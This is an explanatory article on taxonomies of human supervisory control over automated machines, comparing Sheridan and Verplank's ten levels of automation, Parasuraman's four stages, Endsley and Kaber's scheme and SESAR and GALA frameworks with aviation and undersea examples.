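# Levels and modes of human supervisory control: the main taxonomies and how to compare them

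## What is supervisory control, and what do its taxonomies classify?

In supervisory control, a person instructs and oversees a machine that carries out the moment-to-moment control itself. Airline pilots, power station operators and the people who run undersea vehicles or factory robots work this way much of the time. A taxonomy of supervisory control sorts these arrangements into named categories. Engineers, psychologists and standards bodies have proposed many such taxonomies since the late 1970s.

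An autopilot is a familiar example of supervisory control. A pilot flying by hand reads the altimeter, sees that the aircraft has sunk a little, pulls back on the controls and reads the altimeter again. Engineers call this cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting a control loop, and in manual control the person is part of it. When the pilot enters an altitude and switches on the autopilot, the autopilot runs the loop. The pilot still chooses the altitude, checks that the aircraft is holding it, and changes the setting or disconnects the autopilot when something looks wrong. Under full automation, nobody would do these tasks. Supervisory control covers the wide range of arrangements between manual control and full automation.

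The name "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with workplace supervision. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare the operator to a manager. The manager gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. The chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* makes a similar comparison, to a person who works through a talented assistant.

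Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes the loop by sensing the effects of its own actions and correcting them, with only general authorisation and occasional adjustment from the person. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn raw data into a summary display, or a short command into many detailed movements, even if it never checks the outcome. A robot arm that runs through a stored sequence of joint movements after one command, without sensing whether it has gripped anything, meets only the broad definition. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of system they are supervising, because in both cases they see and act only through the computer.

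Neither sense requires a clever machine. The simplest case in the workshop report is a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. At the other extreme one person may direct many machines. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history that runs to the mid-1980s, traces remotely operated robots through six steps:

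1. A person handles the task directly.
2. The person works through displays and controls.
3. A computer improves the displays and executes commands without checking the results.
4. The computer answers the operator's questions, runs simulations and, for short periods, closes the loop itself.
5. One computer stays with the operator while another, at a distance, controls the task.
6. A single person supervises several such processes.

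### What the supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which he and Hennessy described as a repeating cycle.

In *planning*, which comes first, the person decides what the machine should do automatically, sets intermediate goals and determines when it should stop. A pilot, for example, chooses a route and the altitudes along it. In *teaching*, which the workshop report calls instructing, the person puts the plan into a form the machine can execute, for example by entering the route into the flight computer. *Monitoring* means watching the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory and making small adjustments to the settings while it continues. *Intervening* means interrupting the automatic operation to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency by hand, or to make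 a repair. *Learning* means using the experience to plan better next time.

These functions operate on different timescales. The person alternates between monitoring and small adjustments at very short intervals, and returns to instructing the machine after an intervention with a longer delay. Learning feeds into planning more slowly still. The number of functions is partly a matter of convention, since Sheridan's history lists detecting and diagnosing failures as a separate task between monitoring and taking over.

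Sheridan and Hennessy mark monitoring, one of the five, as relevant in all four plant conditions they distinguish: starting or stopping, running normally, running with a fault, and standing idle for maintenance. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* treats monitoring as the operator's primary task, because an operator must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether to step in. How much an operator monitors depends partly on trust. An operator who doubts that the automatic controller will carry out a command may spend a good deal of extra time checking it. The controller's perceived reliability governs this behaviour, whether or not the perception is right.

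The list describes work that must be done, but the person need not do all of it. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of the nuclear power plants of their day. In an extreme abnormality, an electronic trigger started the main safety systems, such as high-pressure coolant injection, and the operators took the follow-up actions. The operators handled less threatening failures entirely themselves. The division of labour within one plant therefore depended on the kind of fault, which makes it awkward to give the whole plant a single label.

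### The Fitts list and the yes-or-no choice

Function allocation is deciding which functions of a system go to people and which to machines. Its best-known tool is the Fitts list, a comparison of people with machines in the third chapter of *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951). Ten psychologists wrote this research plan for the American body developing air traffic control equipment, and the list is named after the plan's editor, Paul Fitts.

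| People appeared better at | Machines of 1951 appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
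| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries rested on measurements. For speed, Henneman and colleagues cited experiments in which pilots, blindfolded and disoriented, had to level an aircraft once they could see again. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they had only the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. The psychologists said other entries were little better than informed opinion. They limited the list to the machines of their day and warned that they could not foresee what engineers might build later.

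Read literally, the Fitts list implies that each function should go to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects the main objections to this rule. The simplest is that the list's entries go out of date. By 2011 computers could match or beat people at recognising faces and reading lips in some circumstances, and machine learning had given them a form of inductive reasoning. Another objection is that the rule cannot settle cases where both parties do the job well or neither does. William Rouse, a systems engineer, asked why a function should belong permanently to one party when either could take it as circumstances changed.

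Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines was itself the mistake. He reasoned that once an engineer can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's, the engineer can build a machine to perform it, so the comparison always leads to replacing the person. He thought designers should instead consider how people and machines complement each other. Fitts himself came to call the effort to compare them "trivial and somewhat misleading". Sidney Dekker and David Woods later objected that automation changes the job rather than simply substituting a machine for a person. It creates new human tasks, with new strengths and weaknesses that designers often fail to anticipate.

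De Winter and Dodou still defend Fitts' list. They treat it as a scientific theory of which functions get automated, and find it simple, plausible and broadly consistent with practice, in which machines do the routine work and people keep diagnosis and planning. They add that complementarity is a useful idea but gives designers no explicit answer about whether to automate something. Researchers are still studying the question; Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Fitts' List Revisited* for a physical task that a person and a robot perform together.

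The defence is reasonable, but it concerns only whether a machine takes over a function, and many of the hard choices in supervisory control come after that. A computer that handles conflicts between aircraft might only point them out, suggest a solution, or issue the instructions itself while a controller watches. The controller's job differs between the three, although in each case the machine has in some sense taken over the function.

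The 1951 report had already gone beyond two answers, setting out four possible roles for people in future air traffic control: none, with the system fully automatic; monitoring an automatic system and taking over in emergencies; performing certain critical functions in a semi-automatic system; and primary control with the help of better computers and displays. Later writers made such gradations explicit. The most influential version was the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). By the time of Wickens, Hollands and colleagues' textbook *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (2015), it was standard to describe automation as a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic.

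### Levels, modes and stages

Some taxonomies are ordered scales, in which category 5 stands for more of something than category 4. The steps need not be equal in size, but the author must say what increases, and it is easy to be unclear about this. Sheridan's six steps for robots are in a sensible historical order, but the early ones concern how much the computer does, the fifth adds distance, and the sixth adds the number of processes per person. Someone who supervises six simple machines is therefore at the last step without having handed more of any one decision to the computer.

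A *level* of automation is a position on an ordered scale of how much of a task the machine does or decides. A *mode* of supervision is the way a person takes part, such as approving, vetoing or monitoring, and the term does not imply that these ways form a scale. A *stage* of automation is the part of the task that the machine takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. Stages follow a rough order in time, but automating a later stage does not necessarily mean more automation than automating an earlier one.

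A single system can be classified by several of these criteria at once. For example, a flight computer might detect a storm ahead, work out a detour, display it to the pilot and fly it if the pilot presses a key.

- **Who decides?** The pilot, although the computer has narrowed the choice to one detour.
- **When is the person involved?** Before the aircraft turns.
- **Which part of the task does the machine take?** It gathers the information, analyses it and carries out the turn. Choosing the action is shared.
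- **How capable is the machine?** Perhaps it copes well with storms at cruising height and badly in the crowded airspace near an airport.

If the computer instead flies the detour after thirty seconds unless the pilot objects, it is no more capable than before and works on the same stages of the task. But the pilot's silence now counts as consent, so a taxonomy based on authority classifies the two versions differently. If the airline keeps the approval key but buys a computer that can handle crowded airspace, only the classification by capability changes. Two people could therefore give this aircraft different labels without either being wrong, because they were classifying by different properties.

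They also need to agree on what they are labelling. Strictly, a taxonomy of supervision classifies an arrangement between person and machine for a particular function under particular conditions. The nuclear plant has one division of labour for extreme faults and another for mild ones, and the autopilot has one when it is on and another when it is off. People often shorten the classification to a statement about the machine, such as "a level 3 system", which omits the conditions.

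### What automation does to the supervisor

Researchers who test whether these distinctions matter usually measure how well the system performs and how it affects the person supervising it. Three terms recur in that work.

*Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A controller with good situation awareness knows where the aircraft are, sees that two of them are converging and expects trouble in a few minutes. *Workload* is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and effort. Henneman and colleagues gave the example of a pilot who is close to overload while making an instrument approach. They noted that a radar operator on the ground or a computer on board could work out which heading to fly instead of the pilot.

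The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of awareness and skill that makes a person slow or unable to take over when automation fails. The 1951 report described both losses before the term existed. It argued that a person cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time beforehand. It also expected that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot would lose some skill at flying by hand. Because people are such poor monitors, the report argued, machines should in general monitor people.

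That last proposal went further than their evidence. They cited studies of people growing bored and inattentive during long inactive watches, but they acknowledged that people monitored electrical substations in industry, and they listed the idea that humans are inefficient monitors among the hypotheses that still needed testing in the workplace. Workload and awareness can fall together. A pilot with little to do for three hours has a low workload, but may not be aware enough of the situation to take over well when the autopilot disconnects.

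## What do the ten levels of automation say?

The ten-level scale comes from a study of undersea teleoperators, which are machines with sensors, and often mechanical arms, that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and William Verplank did the study at their university's Man-Machine Systems Lab between March 1977 and June 1978. In their report, they reviewed the vehicles and their equipment, programming languages for controlling the arms, research on operators' performance and theoretical models of supervisory control. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work in this area, according to a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on another underwater arm.

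The work involved searching for, recovering and handling objects underwater. Divers could do it only down to a certain depth and at considerable risk. Some of it was repetitive enough to automate. One system at the laboratory let an operator store a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it, measured the resistance and repeated these steps until the nut came free. But many undersea jobs were different every time, and Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone yet knew how to build a robot that could do them alone.

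*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), an essay critical of how people later used the scale, explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. They also expected that as computers took over some human functions, others would become more demanding, making good communication between person and computer more important. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the scale responded to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that he and Verplank never intended it as guidance for designers.

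### The ten levels

Most people know the scale from a shorter version, with one line per level, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The list below paraphrases that version and explains what changes at each level.

1. The computer offers no help. The person works out the options, chooses one and carries it out.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options. It has taken over the work of generating them, and the person chooses from the whole set.
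3. The computer narrows the set to a few. It now rejects some options before the person chooses.
4. The computer suggests one option. It has done all the comparing, although the person can still do something else.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The person keeps the decision and hands over the execution.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. The person no longer has to do anything for the action to go ahead.
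7. The computer acts and then always informs the person, who has lost the veto.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked. Finding out what happened is now up to the person.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to. The person can no longer count on finding out.
10. The computer decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

Some of these lines are vague. Levels 2 to 4 do not specify who carries out the chosen action. At level 10, "ignoring" could mean that the computer stops reporting to the person, or that it also stops taking instructions.

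### One decision at four levels

Suppose an operator is guiding an unmanned vehicle towards a wreck when its sonar detects a fishing net across the path. The vehicle's computer finds eight alternative routes.

At level 3, the computer displays the three shortest routes and the operator makes the final choice, but only among those three. If a longer route would have avoided a strong current, the operator may never learn that it existed.

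At level 5, the computer displays its preferred route and follows it only if the operator approves. If the operator is busy with a faulty camera, the vehicle does not set off. The delay may be harmful, particularly if the vehicle is drifting towards the net.

At level 6, the computer displays the same route with a twenty-second countdown. If the operator is still busy with the camera when the countdown ends, the vehicle sets off. The veto protects the operator only if twenty seconds is long enough to notice the message, look at the chart, judge the route and press the key. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, asks a similar question about air traffic control. If automation watches for possible collisions and calls on the controller only when one develops, will the controller have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft?

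At level 7, the vehicle turns immediately and then reports its new route. The operator can order it back, but that is a new decision, made when the vehicle is already moving.

The computer may be equally capable at levels 5, 6 and 7, as with the aircraft's detour round the storm. If the operator doesn't respond, the vehicle does not proceed at level 5 but does at level 6. At level 7, it proceeds whether or not the operator responds.

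### Three variables on one scale

The example involves at least three variables: who proposes the route, who has the authority to choose it, and who is informed. They change at different points on the scale. From level 1 to level 4, the computer does more of the proposing, while the person keeps the authority to choose. From level 5 to level 7, the computer always proposes a single action, and the person gradually loses authority over it.

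Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator is told. The vehicle takes the same route round the net at the same moment at all three levels. At level 7 the operator receives a report, at level 8 the operator has to ask for one, and at level 9 the computer determines whether to send one.

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes the scale as mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less about how person and computer collaborate. This is a fair description of the middle of the scale, but distinguishing authority alone would take only three levels. The person has the final say from level 1 to level 5, the computer has it subject to objection at level 6, and the computer has it outright from level 7 upwards. The remaining distinctions come from the other variables, including a fourth, who carries out the action.

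Johnson and colleagues object that the scale mixes different kinds of activity. They separate the work of the task (getting options, selecting an action and starting it) from the communication that lets two parties share the task (requesting, approving and telling). Even the work of the task is mixed, because getting options is reasoning, selecting is a decision and starting is an action. A move up the scale can change any of these, so the number alone does not show which one has changed.

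The mixture also makes it hard to say what increases from 1 to 10. Reprints of the scale often put "low" beside level 1 and "high" beside level 10. The computer does the same amount of work on the task at levels 7, 8 and 9, so that amount can't explain their order. The order does make sense as a measure of the person's distance from the decision, because an operator who never hears about the detour cannot correct the next one.

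Johnson and colleagues also doubt the order of the lower levels. Whoever gathers the options can also filter them, and a person with no other source of information cannot tell. In the example, a level 2 computer that offers "all" eight routes has already determined which routes count as possible. It might have more influence over the outcome than a level 4 computer whose single suggestion the operator can check against a good chart. This is a strong reason not to treat the scale as a general measure of the computer's power. It is a much weaker objection to the order of levels 5, 6 and 7, where each step takes a definite power away from the person.

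A single scale also leaves out many workable arrangements. An operator might list five acceptable routes in advance and let the vehicle choose among them without asking. The operator then proposes the options, as at level 1, while the computer makes the final choice, as at level 7. Level 5 doesn't specify whether the vehicle reports back, so after the operator approves the route, it covers both a vehicle that confirms it has cleared the net and one that sends nothing.

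Sheridan's own 2014 revision of the list has nine levels, because it leaves out the one at which the computer decides whether to inform the person. Level 9 in that version is therefore the old level 10. He also reworded level 3, so that the computer "prioritizes" the alternatives instead of narrowing them down. A computer that ranks eight routes can still show all of them, whereas one that narrows them to three hides five. Describing a system as "level 3" or "level 9" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which version they are using.

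### What the short version left out

The original table filled three pages. Each level had a description, a column of human functions and a column of computer functions, with arrows between the columns to show how one party's work depended on the other's. Johnson and colleagues reproduce level 6 in an altered form, to which they added the functions for reporting afterwards from level 8. Without those additions, their version of the row contains these functions:

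| Human functions | Computer functions |
|---|---|
| Request options | Get options |
| Request that the computer select an action | Select action |
| Approve action | Start action |

In the accompanying 1978 description, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 version, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The two wordings set different requirements for the time allowed. Whether an operator has plenty of time depends on what the operator is doing and how hard the decision is. Twenty seconds might be plenty for someone already watching the chart but far too little for someone repairing a camera. A restricted time is any time with a limit, so a two-second countdown would qualify. The 1978 wording also states that the computer informs the person, while the 2000 wording only implies it.

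The abridgement also removed the human column. Johnson and colleagues point out that the short list concentrates on the computer, whereas the original made clear that both the human and the computer were involved. In the original row for level 6, the person asks the computer for options and asks it to select one. Johnson and colleagues infer from this that Sheridan and Verplank assumed a supervisor who starts the activity and then monitors it. The short version of level 6 leaves out this assumption, so it fits a vehicle that looks for a detour when the operator requests one equally as well as a vehicle that begins a countdown when the operator did not know there was a problem.

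The two columns also help explain why "semi-autonomous" is a poor name for level 6. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency (the ability to work without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). At level 6, the computer can get the options, select one and start the action, so it is fully self-sufficient for the task. But it does all this at the person's request and subject to their approval, so it has no self-directedness. Rating its autonomy "six out of ten" averages two largely unrelated properties.

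The fuller table also had faults. Johnson and colleagues note that level 6 refers to stopping the computer but includes no function for doing so. It does let the person approve an action, as at level 5. They also argue that the layout suggests a sequence in which each party waits for the other. But to use a veto, the operator has to monitor and assess the computer's plan during the countdown. A designer would have to work out those details with either version.

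According to a footnote in the original, other variations were possible, so Johnson and colleagues felt free to combine level 6 with the reporting rule from level 8. Their hybrid warns the person in time to stop the action and afterwards reports only on request. This combination makes sense, and it confirms that reporting and authority can vary separately.

The table's title also limited the levels to automation in decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant that the computer had full control of one step, but researchers later extended the levels to whole systems of people and machines. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with the driverless vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition to complete a set course. A vehicle could be fully autonomous on the course and still be unable to go to a shop and fetch groceries. Almost any machine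 reaches the top of the scale if the task is small enough, so even the entries that could follow a road but not deal with traffic would count as fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road.

The short version has partly displaced the original in the literature. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, credits the ten levels to Parasuraman and colleagues and does not mention the 1978 report. Cummings describes the ten levels as a later expansion of an earlier framework, although the original table already had ten. Both accounts lead back to the 2000 paper, which is mainly about assigning separate levels to different stages of a task.

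Because the title restricts each level to a single step, the vehicle approaching the net needs more than one label, as the nuclear plant did. Choosing the detour is one step and holding a steady depth is another. The computer might wait for approval of the route, which is level 5, while it adjusts the depth many times a minute without reporting anything, which is closer to level 10.

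## What changes when each stage of a task gets its own level?

Making the detour takes four stages. Before the vehicle can propose a route, its sonar has to detect the net, and the computer has to work out that the net lies across the path. Someone then chooses a route, and something has to steer. The ten levels mainly describe the choice of route. Parasuraman and colleagues gave each stage its own level, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number.

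The four stages are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The table applies them to an air traffic controller's task of keeping aircraft apart.

| Stage | Work involved | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathering and filtering data | The controller looks for aircraft through binoculars | A computer combines several radars and filters the display |
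| Information analysis | Combining data and predicting from it | The controller judges by eye whether two tracks will cross | A computer predicts both paths and raises an alert |
| Decision and action selection | Choosing what to do | The controller thinks of a solution | A computer picks a new altitude for one aircraft |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | The controller gives the instruction by radio | A computer sends the instruction to the aircraft |

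Each stage has its own range, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the levels of the four stages can differ widely. In air traffic control, a computer may predict every conflict while the controller gives every instruction by voice. Conversely, a doctor can reach a diagnosis unaided and enter it into a program that selects the treatment.

### Choosing a level for each stage

The 2000 model came with a design procedure, which the 1978 list lacked. The designer first works out what the task involves at each stage and which levels are possible there, then asks how each level would affect the person. Parasuraman and colleagues use four primary criteria for this: workload, situation awareness, complacency (trusting the automation so much that one stops checking it) and loss of skill. These give a range of acceptable levels. Secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and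 the consequences of a wrong decision or action, then narrow that range.

Suppose trials showed that controllers stayed sufficiently aware of the traffic at any decision level from 3 to 6. If a wrong instruction could cause a collision, the designer would choose a level from the bottom of that range. If a wrong instruction would only delay a flight by a minute, the top of the range might be acceptable.

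Putting human performance first reverses the common habit of giving the computer everything it can do and leaving the operator with the rest. Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe this habit in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The operator is often left with a fragmented set of tasks that is hard to train anyone to do.

The two sets of criteria are hard to separate, however. Kaber and Endsley note that complacency usually develops when automation is highly reliable, so a designer can't predict it without already knowing how reliable the automation is. Unreliable automation instead adds to the operator's workload through false alarms. The designer therefore has to repeat the procedure, revising the first choice of levels after applying the secondary criteria.

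### The air traffic control example

Parasuraman and colleagues applied the procedure to future air traffic control. They recommended high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, if the automation proved reliable. They accepted high levels for decisions only where the risk was low. For riskier decisions, they recommended that the computer do no more than suggest a solution, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale.

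Their advice on implementation depended on how heavily the decision stage was automated. If designers did automate risky decisions heavily, the controller should keep some part in carrying them out, because having to issue the instruction gives the controller a last chance to notice that it is wrong.

For example, two aircraft might be approaching the same point at the same altitude in busy airspace. Under these recommendations, a computer combines the radar data, predicts the conflict and suggests that one aircraft climb. The controller checks for other traffic above it, accepts or rejects the suggestion, and gives the instruction. The ten-level scale would record this as level 4, which describes the decision well but doesn't show that the controller might never have noticed the conflict without the computer.

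It also omits the risk that the computer filters out a third aircraft and the controller, despite having full authority over the decision, approves a climb into that aircraft's path. Keeping the decision stage at level 4 offers little protection against a mistake made two stages earlier, so the condition about reliability matters a great deal.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also divided tasks into four functions, a year before the 2000 model, but it kept a single numbered scale. Endsley and Kaber wanted to keep operators involved. In their 1997 article, they argued that people are poorly suited to three roles that remove them from direct control: supervising an automatic controller, watching for rare events, and accepting or rejecting another party's actions.

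The four functions are:

- **Monitoring:** scanning displays to see what the system is doing.
- **Generating:** coming up with options or strategies.
- **Selecting:** deciding on one of them.
- **Implementing:** carrying it out.

The scheme assigns each function to the human, the computer or both. Endsley and Kaber wanted it to work for piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remotely operated machines. In all of these, operators must divide their attention among several tasks and have little time.

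| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
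| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Level 9 is called "supervisory control", a much narrower use of the term than Sheridan's. The computer generates options, selects one and implements it, and the person's only role is to share the monitoring with the computer.

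A designer can see from each row of the table which work the person no longer does, which the short version of the ten-level scale often leaves unclear. At level 3, the person does all the thinking about what to do and the computer carries it out. At level 7, the computer draws up the options and the person must pick from them.

But on three of the nine steps between levels, the computer gains work in one function and gives some up in another, so whether the higher level is more automated depends on which function one considers more important. From level 3 to 4, the computer gains a share in generating options but loses sole responsibility for implementation. From 6 to 7, it takes over generating completely, but selecting returns to the human. From 7 to 8, it gains work in selecting and gives some up in generating.

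"Both" is also a broad category that would cover a computer that contributes one option out of ten and a computer that contributes nine. Sharing a function does not necessarily produce results between those of the human alone and the computer alone. In Endsley and Kaber's own experiment, performance was worse when the two generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Three possible allocations for each of four functions give 81 combinations, of which the taxonomy includes ten.

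Endsley and Kaber's 1999 scheme puts most of the information work under monitoring and splits the decision into generating options and selecting one, so it is better at distinguishing a computer that proposes solutions from one that chooses between them. The 2000 scheme from Parasuraman and colleagues treats the decision as one stage but separates gathering information from analysing it, so it is better at distinguishing a radar display from a tool that predicts collisions. Neither division necessarily matches what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a later article by Kaber, share his doubt that models built on human information processing describe how operators behave in complex systems.

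### Levels worded separately for each stage

The ten-level scale makes distinctions suited to the decision stage of the 2000 model, so anyone classifying the other three stages has to invent equivalents. For example, the veto at level 6 makes sense for a decision, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a radar that gathers data continuously.

Luca Save, a human factors researcher, faced this problem while working for SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. His project needed to compare existing tools and draw lessons for new ones. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2011), one use of the project's guidance is to identify the right level for an existing or planned tool. The report advises designers to use the guidance early, while they are still free to choose a level systematically.

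Save (2014) explains in *Not all or nothing, not all the same* that the original ten points were essentially about decisions. Adapting them to the other stages required considerable changes, including a different number of levels for each stage. Save and his colleague Feuerberg published the resulting taxonomy in 2012. The project team developed it from theory and by analysing 26 examples of automation in aircraft and on the ground.

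The taxonomy is a matrix with a column for each stage:

| Column | Range | Levels above the manual one |
|---|---|---|
| A. Information acquisition | A0 to A5 | 5 |
| B. Information analysis | B0 to B5 | 5 |
| C. Decision and action selection | C0 to C6 | 6 |
| D. Action implementation | D0 to D8 | 8 |

The levels in each column are worded to fit the kind of work that column covers. At B0, for example, the person does the analysis in working memory. The decision column starts with human decisions, moves through two forms of automated support, and ends with three levels at which the system decides. The implementation column starts with manual action and distinguishes help with individual steps from help with a whole sequence of actions.

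Rating each stage separately can show that automation has changed at one stage but not another. Save's example is the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells them what manoeuvre to fly. Normally the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by following the display. Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot, if it is already on, flies the manoeuvre itself. Save puts the decision at C4 in both versions, because the system selects the manoeuvre either way, but implementation rises from D2 to D6.

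Save disagrees with some people outside the flight deck who concluded that the new version took the pilot out of the loop. The crew still have to watch the manoeuvre, can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, and must communicate with air traffic control. His profile supports his view, since D6 is two levels below the top of the column.

But the unchanged C4 hides a difference in what happens if the pilot does nothing. The aircraft manoeuvres in the Airbus version but not in the ordinary one. The matrix records this only as a change in implementation, although it also changes what the pilot's lack of response means, as in the storm detour.

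The SESAR examples also gave Save reason to doubt that designers should aim for the top of each column. Some tools for detecting conflicts between aircraft run only when the controller asks, while others raise an alert automatically. Both analyse information, but the automatic alerts are at a higher level. The alerts worked better in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the computer predicted their paths less accurately, and the resulting false alarms undermined the alerts. The on-request tools remained useful there.

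A similar result came from an arrival manager, a tool that helps controllers sequence incoming aircraft. One version showed roughly how much time an aircraft should gain or lose, while another gave an exact speed and a time to begin the descent. Terrain and airspace restrictions often made the exact instructions impractical, although they should have produced a more orderly sequence. Controllers preferred the vaguer version because they could delay an aircraft in whatever way suited the traffic. When they could not follow the exact instructions, they had little choice but to ignore the tool.

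Later designers have gone further in fitting the wording of the levels to each stage. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme from Airbus Defence and Space with six levels, 0 to 5, at every stage. For information acquisition, the upper levels depend on who controls the criteria for filtering data, a distinction that suits a filter better than a veto would. At level 2 the support follows the user's settings. At level 3 the system or its designers set the criteria, but the operator can change them. At level 4 the operator can see the criteria but not change them, and at level 5 the operator can neither see nor change them.

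Wording the levels separately for each stage makes a taxonomy harder to apply. Ruscio and colleagues observe that some frameworks require specialist knowledge, for example to separate sensation from perception, and that even experts can struggle to tell certain levels apart. With four columns, analysts must also classify every function four times, where the older scale required one classification.

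### Why profiles have no single order

When each of four stages has its own level, it may be impossible to say which of two systems is more automated. In a hypothetical example, every stage has ten levels, from 1 (manual) to 10 (fully automatic).

| | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Implementation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| System B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

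Suppose System A and System B both help an air traffic controller. System A gathers and filters nearly all the data, does much of the analysis and offers a short list of solutions. The controller picks one and gives every instruction by radio. System B helps less with following the traffic, so the controller does more of the looking and interpreting. It proposes one solution and, if the controller approves, carries out much of it.

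The two systems have the same average level, but the controllers' jobs are very different. With System A, the controller stays practised at giving instructions but depends heavily on the computer's picture of the traffic. If the filter hides an aircraft, the controller may have no reason to suspect it. With System B, the controller can check the computer's suggestion against a more independent picture, but a hasty approval can put a bad suggestion into effect. The two controllers would need different training, and engineers would test the systems for different failures.

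One could call a profile higher than another only if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. This rule gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, (8,6,3,1) is higher than (7,6,3,1), but A and B are unranked because A is higher at the first two stages and B is higher at the last two.

Such pairs are common. Four stages with ten levels each give 10,000 possible profiles. The rule ranks none of the 540 profiles that average exactly 4.5 above another, and it can rank only about 18% of all pairs of different profiles. That proportion could be much higher for real systems, whose profiles are not random, because designers often automate the early stages before the later ones.

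Averaging ranks any two systems or ties them, but it requires assuming that a level is worth the same at every stage and that all the steps between levels are equal in size. There is no good reason to believe either. Doubling the weight of the decision stage gives System A a total of 21 and System B a total of 23, while doubling the weight of acquisition instead gives A 26 and B 22. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which the profiles do not determine.

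Save gives a practical case of the same difficulty. Whether automation is more advanced in aircraft or in air traffic control depends on the stage being compared. In the SESAR examples, the aircraft systems mostly implemented actions, while the ground systems mostly acquired and analysed information, and the ground tools for doing so were generally more sophisticated. People sometimes say that aircraft automation is more advanced overall. Pilots' work involves more physical action, and people more readily recognise a machine that takes over an action as "real" automation.

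### What degree of automation adds

Researchers still have a reason to rank systems on a single scale. Many suspect that more automation improves performance while everything works but makes matters worse when the automation fails. To test this, they must be able to tell which of two systems is more automated. They use *degree of automation* to mean the overall amount of automation, counting both how many stages are automated and how far each one is. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) presents a model of this trade-off and defends the model against Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

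The concept rests on three rules, each of which applies when everything else is equal:

- A higher level at the same stage means more automation.
- Automation of a later stage means more automation than the same level at an earlier stage.
- Higher levels combined with more automated stages mean more automation.

Two versions of an arrival manager are easy to compare. Ruscio and colleagues give a typical one the profile A3, B5, C2, D0. It gathers and analyses the data and preselects advice for the controller to approve, but the controller instructs the aircraft. They also describe a possible extension to A3, B5, C3, D4, in which the controller can veto the preselected instructions and the system sends arrival times to the aircraft. The extended version has a higher degree of automation because it matches the original at the first two stages and exceeds it at the other two.

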